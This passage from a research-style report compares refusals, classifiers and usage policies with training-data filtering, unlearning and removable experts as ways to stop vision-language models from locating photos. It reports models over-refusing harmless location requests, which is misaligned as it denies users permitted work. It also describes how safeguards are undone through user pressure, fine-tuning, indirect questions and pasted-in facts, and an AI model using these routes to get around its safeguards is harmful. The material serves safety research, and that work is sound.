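| Fall in over-disclosure | 12.9 points | 30.4 points |
| Average loss on the general benchmarks | 1.1 points | 1.4 points |
| Suppression cost | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| Rise in answers with too little detail | 1.7 points | 13.5 points |

The last row shows that fine-tuning did much more damage to the model's helpfulness on users' harmless location questions. Fine-tuning is slightly better on suppression cost, but the general benchmarks don't measure this helpfulness.

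The loss of usefulness also varied a great deal between models, as it did in Ko and colleagues' experiments on account linking. Fine-tuning reduced InstructBLIP's VQAv2 score from 75.6% to 43.9% without reducing over-disclosure at all. Even the instruction reduced this model's score to 8.6%. A developer therefore has to measure the loss on the model it plans to release, particularly because these four models are far smaller and weaker than the leading models of 2026.

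### What Anthropic forbids

Developers also set rules for users. Anthropic's *Usage Policy* prohibits tracking people's location, movements or online activities without their consent, and gives facial recognition as an example of banned surveillance. It prohibits identifying or locating people from anonymous or pseudonymous activity "in order to harass, intimidate, surveil, or cause harm to the target". The policy also forbids building or improving tools for banned surveillance. According to Business Today's *Anthropic tightens Claude AI rules on model abuse, elections, weapons and surveillance*, the revised policy takes effect on 12 November 2026.

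Anthropic's separate guidance on agents, *Using Agents According to Our Usage Policy* (2026), tells users not to have agents use facial recognition or biometric identification software or websites. Otherwise, a model that refuses to name a face could pass the photo to a dedicated system.

The policy does not ban all work on finding out where photos were taken. It permits journalism, authorised security research and tracking that people have agreed to, as long as nobody uses them for a prohibited purpose. Anthropic may also agree different restrictions with some government customers if it judges the safeguards adequate.

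These rules depend largely on the user's purpose, while the labels in VLM-GeoPrivacy depend on the content of the photo. Neither is enough by itself. A journalist checking a report and a stalker looking for a former partner could upload the same photo and ask the same question. A model that considers only the photo has to treat them alike, but considering their purpose means relying on what they say. Even when a user is only curious, the answer could endanger the photo's subject.

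Anthropic can look across a user's activity for signs of what they are trying to do, and it warns, restricts or suspends accounts that break the rules. Its *Threat Intelligence Report September 2026* (2026) lists surveillance among seven kinds of misuse that Anthropic disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. The company says it used what it learned to strengthen its safeguards. However, these cases don't show how many others it missed.

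Anthropic announced new classifiers in September 2026, when it published its photo and text location tests. The announcement's introduction presents them as a response to misuse for both surveillance and conventional weapons. The more detailed description mentions only requests related to weapons development, so the announcement is not good evidence that Claude now blocks requests to locate photos. Anthropic expects these classifiers to make mistakes because the same engineering skills have harmless uses. A classifier for photo location would make similar mistakes with harmless requests from travellers and journalists.

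### Wrong refusals and failed refusals

Models that refuse too often block useful work. *Nowhere to Hide?*, a Privacy International report mainly about the dangers of locating photos, acknowledges that locating them can also support investigative journalism and robot development. If every model behaved as Claude Sonnet 4 did on VLM-GeoPrivacy, people doing this work would lose much of the benefit, even though the models would still be able to locate photos.

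A control on answers is at least easy to adjust. If a classifier blocks too many travellers, the developer can change the threshold the same day. The developer can also relax the control for particular users, which it could not do if it had deleted the knowledge from the only copy of the model. Anthropic already lets users apply for adjusted safeguards in cybersecurity and the life sciences. A similar programme for investigators could reduce wrong refusals, although some journalists might not want to tell an AI company what they are working on.

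Refusals can also fail when a user is determined to get an answer. Yang and colleagues found that most models revealed more under pressure, with GPT-5's over-disclosure rising from 47.6% to as much as 61.1%. About 40% of the photos permit an exact answer, so a model that gave the exact place every time would score roughly 61%. Claude Sonnet 4 was much more resistant to pressure.

The steering method was also less reliable under pressure. In one of Chen and colleagues' tests, Qwen2.5-VL-3B revealed too much on 55.0% of photos with steering and 47.3% without it. Steering can push a model towards more detail, so it does harm when the router misclassifies a photo as harmless. Building the router with examples of such pressure helped in several cases, but the researchers already knew about those kinds of pressure, and the improvement may not carry over to new ones.

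A company that runs a model on its own servers can respond to such failures by updating its classifiers, watching for repeated attempts and closing accounts. It loses these options once it releases the weights. Whoever downloads the model decides whether to use an instruction, a classifier or a steering vector. Refusal training comes with the weights, but anyone who has the weights can change them.

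This matters because open models such as Kimi K3 already locate photos well. Anthropic calls for urgent research into more robust ways to make openly released models safe.

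## Removing the knowledge from the model

Unlike refusal, knowledge removal aims to leave none of the targeted facts in the weights for a determined user to extract. A developer can keep the facts out of the training data, delete them from the trained model, or concentrate them in one part of the network and remove that part.

The ideal experiment would delete what a vision-language model knows about road markings, bollards and similar clues, then measure how well it locates photos and does other work. A limited search found no such experiment on geographical knowledge. The closest study was *Towards Reasoning-Preserving Unlearning in Multimodal Large Language Models*, in which Li, Yao and colleagues (2025) deleted personal facts about invented people, including where they lived, and checked whether the models could still reason.

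Most other evidence is indirect because it comes from language models and concerns dangerous biology, hacking or medicine. According to *On the Robustness of Machine Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), vision-language models have entangled representations of images and text, which may also make them harder to edit.

### Filtering the training data

O'Brien, Casper and colleagues (2025), in *Deep Ignorance*, tried to train language models with little knowledge of the biology relevant to weapons. A language model first listed key terms from about 24,000 documents on the subject. Software then searched the training data for these terms and kept the documents that contained few or none, roughly 92% of the total. In the full version of the filter, a small classifier checked the rest and removed those that seemed to be about the subject. The classifier used less than 1% of the computing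 needed to train the model.

The researchers trained models with 6.9 billion parameters from scratch on filtered and unfiltered data. The filtered models knew far less about the target subject, with no observed loss of unrelated abilities. They also withstood up to 10,000 steps of fine-tuning on 300 million tokens about the missing subject, over ten times as much as models protected after training could withstand.

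However, even the unfiltered model was weak. The researchers trained it only until it answered about half the questions on the target subject correctly, where guessing would score 25%. Filtering might reduce a stronger model's performance in neighbouring subjects by more.

Rathi and Radford (2026), in *Shaping capabilities with token-level data filtering*, filtered single tokens from the training data, whereas a document filter has to discard a whole page to remove one sentence. They tried to remove medical knowledge while preserving biology. In one version, the medical tokens stayed in the model's input, but the model was not trained to predict them. In the other, a blank marker replaced them.

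Filtering tokens worked better than filtering documents. A token-filtered model with 1.8 billion parameters predicted medical text only as well as an unfiltered model trained with about 1/7,000 of the compute. For document filtering, the fraction was about 1/30. The token-filtered models scored close to chance on two sets of medical exam questions, with no noticeable loss in biology or other subjects. For the same loss of medical knowledge, token filtering also harmed the prediction of biology papers less than document filtering did.

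Filtering became more effective as the models grew, which matters because larger models recall more rare facts. But a filter has to catch even brief mentions. Rathi and Radford point out that GPT-2 learned some French from short quotations in English web pages. A model could learn about bollards from single sentences in travel blogs.

Photos make the knowledge harder to remove. A text filter could find a GeoGuessr guide, but it would probably keep a holiday photo captioned "On the road near Bergen". Thousands of such photos could teach a vision-language model what Norwegian edge lines look like, even if no sentence in its training data mentioned them. To prevent this, a developer would have to remove place names from captions of road scenes, which would also make the model worse at recognising places that tourists ask about.

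In *DETER*, Glarou and Jaggi (2026) alternated ordinary training on filtered data with steps that pushed the model away from medical text. Bringing their one-billion-parameter model up to the level of an unfiltered one then took over 20 times as many tokens of medical papers as it did after filtering alone.

### Unlearning after training

Filtering is no help with a model that already exists. Unlearning changes the weights of a finished model, usually by minimising a sum of two losses:

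total loss = forget loss + γ × retain loss

The forget loss is high while the model still handles the unwanted text well. The retain loss rises when the model changes its behaviour on text it should still handle. The developer chooses γ, the weight given to preserving other abilities.

One common method, representation misdirection for unlearning (RMU), scrambles the model's hidden states for unwanted text by pushing them towards a random direction. It keeps the hidden states for other text close to their original values.

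Many unlearning methods for vision-language models change only the part that writes text, not the part that processes images. According to *Object Hallucination-Free Reinforcement Unlearning for Vision-Language Models* (2026), a model edited this way may stop naming a concept but still recognise it. For example, when shown a road photo, it might never write "Norway" but still pick Norway from a list of countries.

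The same study proposes changing the visual encoder instead. This may work for some concepts, but an encoder that discarded road markings would make the model worse at describing any road.

### Moving the knowledge into removable experts

Many large models are mixtures of experts. Each layer contains many small sub-networks, called experts, and a router that picks a few of them for each token. Qwen3.5-35B-A3B, for example, has 256 experts in each layer and the router picks eight at a time. Jin, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Towards Architectural-Level Safety Control*, used this structure to move hazardous knowledge into experts that they could then cut out. Their method, REX, has four steps:

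1. Find the experts that hazardous text uses more than ordinary text does. Add copies of eight of them to each layer and weaken the originals.
2. Train the model on both kinds of text. Hazardous text changes only the new experts, while ordinary text changes only the old ones. The router learns to send hazardous tokens to the new experts.
3. Cut out the new experts and apply a light round of RMU to the rest.
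4. Put the new experts back for any further training, then cut them out again before releasing the model.

The researchers measured hazardous knowledge with WMDP, a multiple-choice test on which guessing scores 25%. Cutting out the new experts lowered Qwen3.5's accuracy on the biology questions from 83.2% to 62.9%, and the RMU step lowered it further to 32.4%. Putting the new experts back into the final model raised its accuracy to 80.8%, so those experts held the knowledge. In another of the three models tested, cutting out the same number of randomly chosen old experts made almost no difference.

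The model also lost general knowledge, but mostly in subjects close to the target. The researchers tested this with MMLU, a set of exam-style questions, and separated its ten biology and health subjects from the others.

| Model | Biology and health | Other subjects | Share of the total fall due to biology and health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.5 | 86.9% → 66.9% | 81.7% → 79.0% | 57% |
| Intern-S2 | 88.7% → 68.2% | 84.4% → 83.2% | 75% |
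| Gemma 4 | 81.5% → 59.8% | 73.1% → 70.3% | 58% |

The ten subjects contained 15% of the questions but accounted for 57–75% of the fall. Removing hacking knowledge had a similar effect on a smaller scale. Four computer science subjects, with 3% of the questions, accounted for 27–46% of the fall.

The suppression cost depends heavily on which subjects count. For Qwen3.5 and biology, it is 2.7 ÷ 50.8, or about 0.05, if only the other subjects count, and 20.0 ÷ 50.8, or about 0.39, if only biology and health count. Similarly, deleting what a model knows about road markings and bollards might hardly affect its chemistry but make it noticeably worse at explaining foreign traffic rules.

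Part of this loss may come from removing knowledge rather than hiding it. As a control, the researchers applied the light round of RMU to the original Intern-S2, without moving anything into new experts. Its hazardous score fell to 33.3%, almost as low as with REX (29.6%), and it lost only 2.9 points in biology and health, compared with 20.5 for REX. But ordinary fine-tuning brought its hazardous score back to 81.0%, compared with 55.0% for REX, so RMU alone had mostly made the knowledge harder to reach.

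Fine-tuning raised Qwen3.5's hazardous score only from 32.4% to 42.8% when the researchers put the new experts back during the fine-tuning and cut them out afterwards. This result is less reassuring than it looks, because a person who downloads the public model doesn't have those experts. When the researchers fine-tuned the model without them, its score rose to 63.0%, even though they had taken the life sciences out of the fine-tuning data. Someone who deliberately trained it on biology could probably restore more of the knowledge.

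A practical advantage of this method is that it gives the developer two models, a full one for approved users and a reduced one for everyone else. For example, an investigative journalist could use the full model to recognise bollards, which the public version could not do. *The Effectiveness and Durability of Pretraining Data Filtering in Protein Language Models* (2026) notes the same advantage in earlier methods that confine the knowledge to a few parameters from the start of training.

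### Real dependence or blunt methods

Jin and colleagues' results suggest that most of the damage stays close to the targeted knowledge, but Li and colleagues found damage to reasoning. They took two vision-language models that had learned about invented people from photos and profiles, and used several methods to make the models forget some of those people. Another model scored each written chain of reasoning on whether it was valid and supported by the evidence. Every method that changed the weights lowered this score, both for the people the models were meant to forget and for those they were meant to remember. Li and colleagues conclude that changing the weights inevitably disturbs the computations behind reasoning.

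The models could reason before anyone taught them about the invented people, so their reasoning cannot have depended on knowing where those people lived. The harm to their reasoning must come from how the removal methods change the model. The test also covers only reasoning about people's profiles, so it may partly measure damage to related knowledge.

Wang, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *Reasoning Model Unlearning*, show how much the choice of method matters. They found that after ordinary RMU, a model could give the wrong answer but still reveal hazardous information in its written reasoning. They therefore scrambled the hidden states for that reasoning too. In one version, R²MU, they also added a third loss that kept the hidden states for worked mathematics solutions close to their original values. The table shows the results for an 8-billion-parameter model. The reasoning score is the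 average of three tests of difficult mathematics and science.

| Version | Hazardous questions right | Reasoning | General knowledge (MMLU) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original model | 61.8% | 52.7% | 53.0% |
| Without protection for reasoning | 32.4% | 0.0% | 45.6% |
| With protection (R²MU) | 30.9% | 52.6% | 46.4% |

Both versions forgot hazardous biology about equally well, but the unprotected version lost all measured reasoning ability and the protected version lost almost none. Counting only reasoning as useful, the suppression cost is 1.80 without the protection and less than 0.01 with it. Someone who had seen only the unprotected version might have concluded that hazardous biology could not be removed without also removing mathematical reasoning.

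General-knowledge scores fell by about 7 points in both versions. The extra loss term protected worked mathematics but seems to have protected little else. This narrow protection may also explain why R²MU failed in Li and colleagues' tests, where models often got stuck repeating words such as "wait". Those tests required reasoning about photos and personal profiles, which mathematics examples may not protect.

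*Open Vocabulary Domain Unlearning* (2026) covers models that match images with text. It reports that when an earlier method made a model forget paintings, the model's accuracy on ImageNet, an object-recognition test, fell by roughly 35%. A new method kept accuracy close to the original, so recognising everyday objects evidently didn't require the knowledge of paintings.

In the REX experiments, removing hacking knowledge from Gemma 4 also lowered its score on school-level mathematics problems from 71.4% to 53.6%. Ordinary fine-tuning brought the mathematics score back to 69.9%, while the hacking score was still only 34.0%, compared with 50.8% originally. The model could do the mathematics without most of the hacking knowledge, so the initial drop in its mathematics score was a side effect of the removal procedure.

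The evidence therefore suggests that most of the harm to reasoning comes from blunt methods. The harm to neighbouring knowledge is harder to dismiss, because biology scores recovered only partly after the same fine-tuning. However, the fine-tuning data contained no life sciences material from which the models could have relearned biology.

All these experiments delete facts from a model and then test it mostly on those facts. They show that a model can lose facts and still reason, but not that an inference fails when the facts are gone, since the model may still reach the answer from other cues.

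Li and colleagues' own remedy, R-MUSE, adjusts the hidden states while the model writes and leaves the weights unchanged, like the steering methods that control how much location detail a model reveals. It finds a direction that separates recalling the unwanted facts from declining to give them, then removes the part of that direction that overlaps with step-by-step reasoning. It doesn't intervene on questions that seem unrelated. On one set of questions for Qwen2.5-VL-7B, accuracy about the forgotten people fell from 60.7% to 32.5%, while accuracy about the others hardly changed (54.1% to 54.0%). Because the facts are still in the weights, R-MUSE is closer to making the model refuse to give them than to removing them.

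### Putting the facts back

O'Brien and colleagues gave their filtered models the missing information in the prompt, as a search tool might, and the models could use it. Filtering had removed the knowledge but not the ability to read a passage and apply it, a general ability that most useful work requires.

If a developer removed a model's knowledge of bollards and road markings, a user could still paste in a players' guide to them along with the photo they want to locate. A model with web access could find such a guide itself. To prevent this, the developer would have to make the model unable to use the guide, which is much harder to do without also making it unable to use a manual or a textbook.

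O'Brien and colleagues found that a second defence, circuit breaking, helped. It resembles RMU and trains a model so that unwanted material scrambles its hidden states, even when that material is in the prompt. But no defence they tested, alone or combined with filtering, withstood someone who both fine-tuned the model and supplied the facts.

Removing knowledge probably helps less when the model can easily search for what was removed. Deleting its knowledge of the Stags Head pub would achieve little, because the name on the pub is easy to look up. A faint dashed edge line would probably be harder to look up, because a model that has never learned that edge lines vary between countries might not search for them, or might describe them too poorly to find the right page. Removing knowledge of unremarkable visual cues may therefore protect people better than removing knowledge of names, although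 nobody seems to have tested this.

A company that runs the model on its own servers can also restrict what the search tool returns, but someone who has downloaded the model can connect it to any search engine.

### Working the facts out again

A model may also reach a deleted fact without outside help. Qian, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Leak-Resistant Unlearning*, give the example of a model that can no longer state Tom Cruise's nationality but can still name the continent his country is on. They tested six unlearning methods on three language models, using direct questions and six kinds of question that require several steps. They measured forgetting as the share of the original accuracy that a model lost:

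forgetting = 1 − (accuracy after unlearning ÷ accuracy before)

The results varied widely with the form of the question. After one method, Llama 3.1 8B lost 72% of its accuracy on direct questions but only 33% on questions it could answer by eliminating alternatives. Expert players also use elimination to narrow down a photo's location. In another case, Qwen3-14B lost 80% of its accuracy on direct questions and none on questions that required reasoning backwards from a false consequence. With some other methods, models forgot more on elimination questions than on direct ones, so checking a removal requires more than one type of question.

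Such a leak has two possible explanations. The fact may still be in the weights, and the indirect question may retrieve it in a way that the unlearning didn't block. Or the fact may be gone, and the model may have derived it from others that it kept. Better unlearning could fix the first problem. To fix the second, a developer would have to delete the supporting facts too, and the model would lose more useful knowledge with each one.

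How much related knowledge to remove is partly a policy decision. Yoon and colleagues ask whether a model that must forget that Paris is the capital of France should also avoid saying that the Eiffel Tower is in the French capital. Someone deleting a model's knowledge of Norwegian roads would have to decide whether to also delete its knowledge of the yellow centre lines, the snow poles and the spelling of village names.

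Road markings are hard to derive by reasoning. The length of the dashes on Norwegian roads, for example, is a convention, so a model could not work it out from physics or history if filtering removed every trace of it from the training data. But the user wants to know the country, and the model might identify it without knowing the length of the dashes.

Barez and colleagues consider privacy the most viable use of unlearning because it involves specific, identifiable data, such as one person's records. That description fits a stored link between a name and a face, but not working out where a photo was taken or comparing two writing styles, because no particular record contains the answer.

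### Refusal and removal compared

The table compares refusal with the three kinds of removal. For removable experts, the effect of prompts and search is an assumption based on the results for filtering.

| Approach | Main cost | What can undo it | Where it fits best |
|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal | Harmless requests that the model declines | Persistent users, or changes to the weights | Inferences that rest on general reasoning or broad knowledge |
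| Filtering | A new training run, and some neighbouring knowledge | Facts from a prompt or search, or long fine-tuning | Narrow facts that the developer can identify before training |
| Unlearning | Neighbouring knowledge, and reasoning if the method is blunt | Short fine-tuning, indirect questions, or facts from a prompt or search | Small sets of narrow facts in a model whose weights stay private |
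| Removable experts | Extra training, and neighbouring knowledge | Fine-tuning, in part, or facts from a prompt or search | Narrow facts that some approved users still need |

If an inference depends on narrow knowledge, removing that knowledge is better than relying on refusals. The lost facts have few other uses, and the model doesn't have to recognise and decline each unwanted request. Filtering the facts out of the training data also still works after the developer releases the weights, at least until someone uses a lot of computing power to fine-tune the model or supplies the missing facts.

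If the inference depends on general reasoning, refusal is the only one of these approaches that preserves the useful ability. Refusal can have little direct effect on other skills, as with steering, which usually lowered the models' scores on general tests by less than 3 percentage points.

Broad world knowledge is the hardest kind to remove without harming the rest of the model. The damage from REX fell mainly on related subjects, and knowledge of plants, buildings and languages is related to a great many others. Having the model refuse to locate a road photo would do less damage, but this protection would last only while the developer controls the model.

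Mistakes in removal are also harder to correct than mistaken refusals. Restoring filtered facts takes more training, and the developer may not discover which harmless tasks needed them until users complain. Removable experts reduce this risk because the developer can keep the full model.

A developer can also combine the two approaches by filtering out the narrow facts and using refusals for the inferences that the model can still make from everything else in the photo. Removing knowledge of a subject doesn't necessarily make it harder for a model to recognise questions it should refuse. Rathi and Radford found that their token-filtered models learned to refuse medical questions better than the unfiltered model did.
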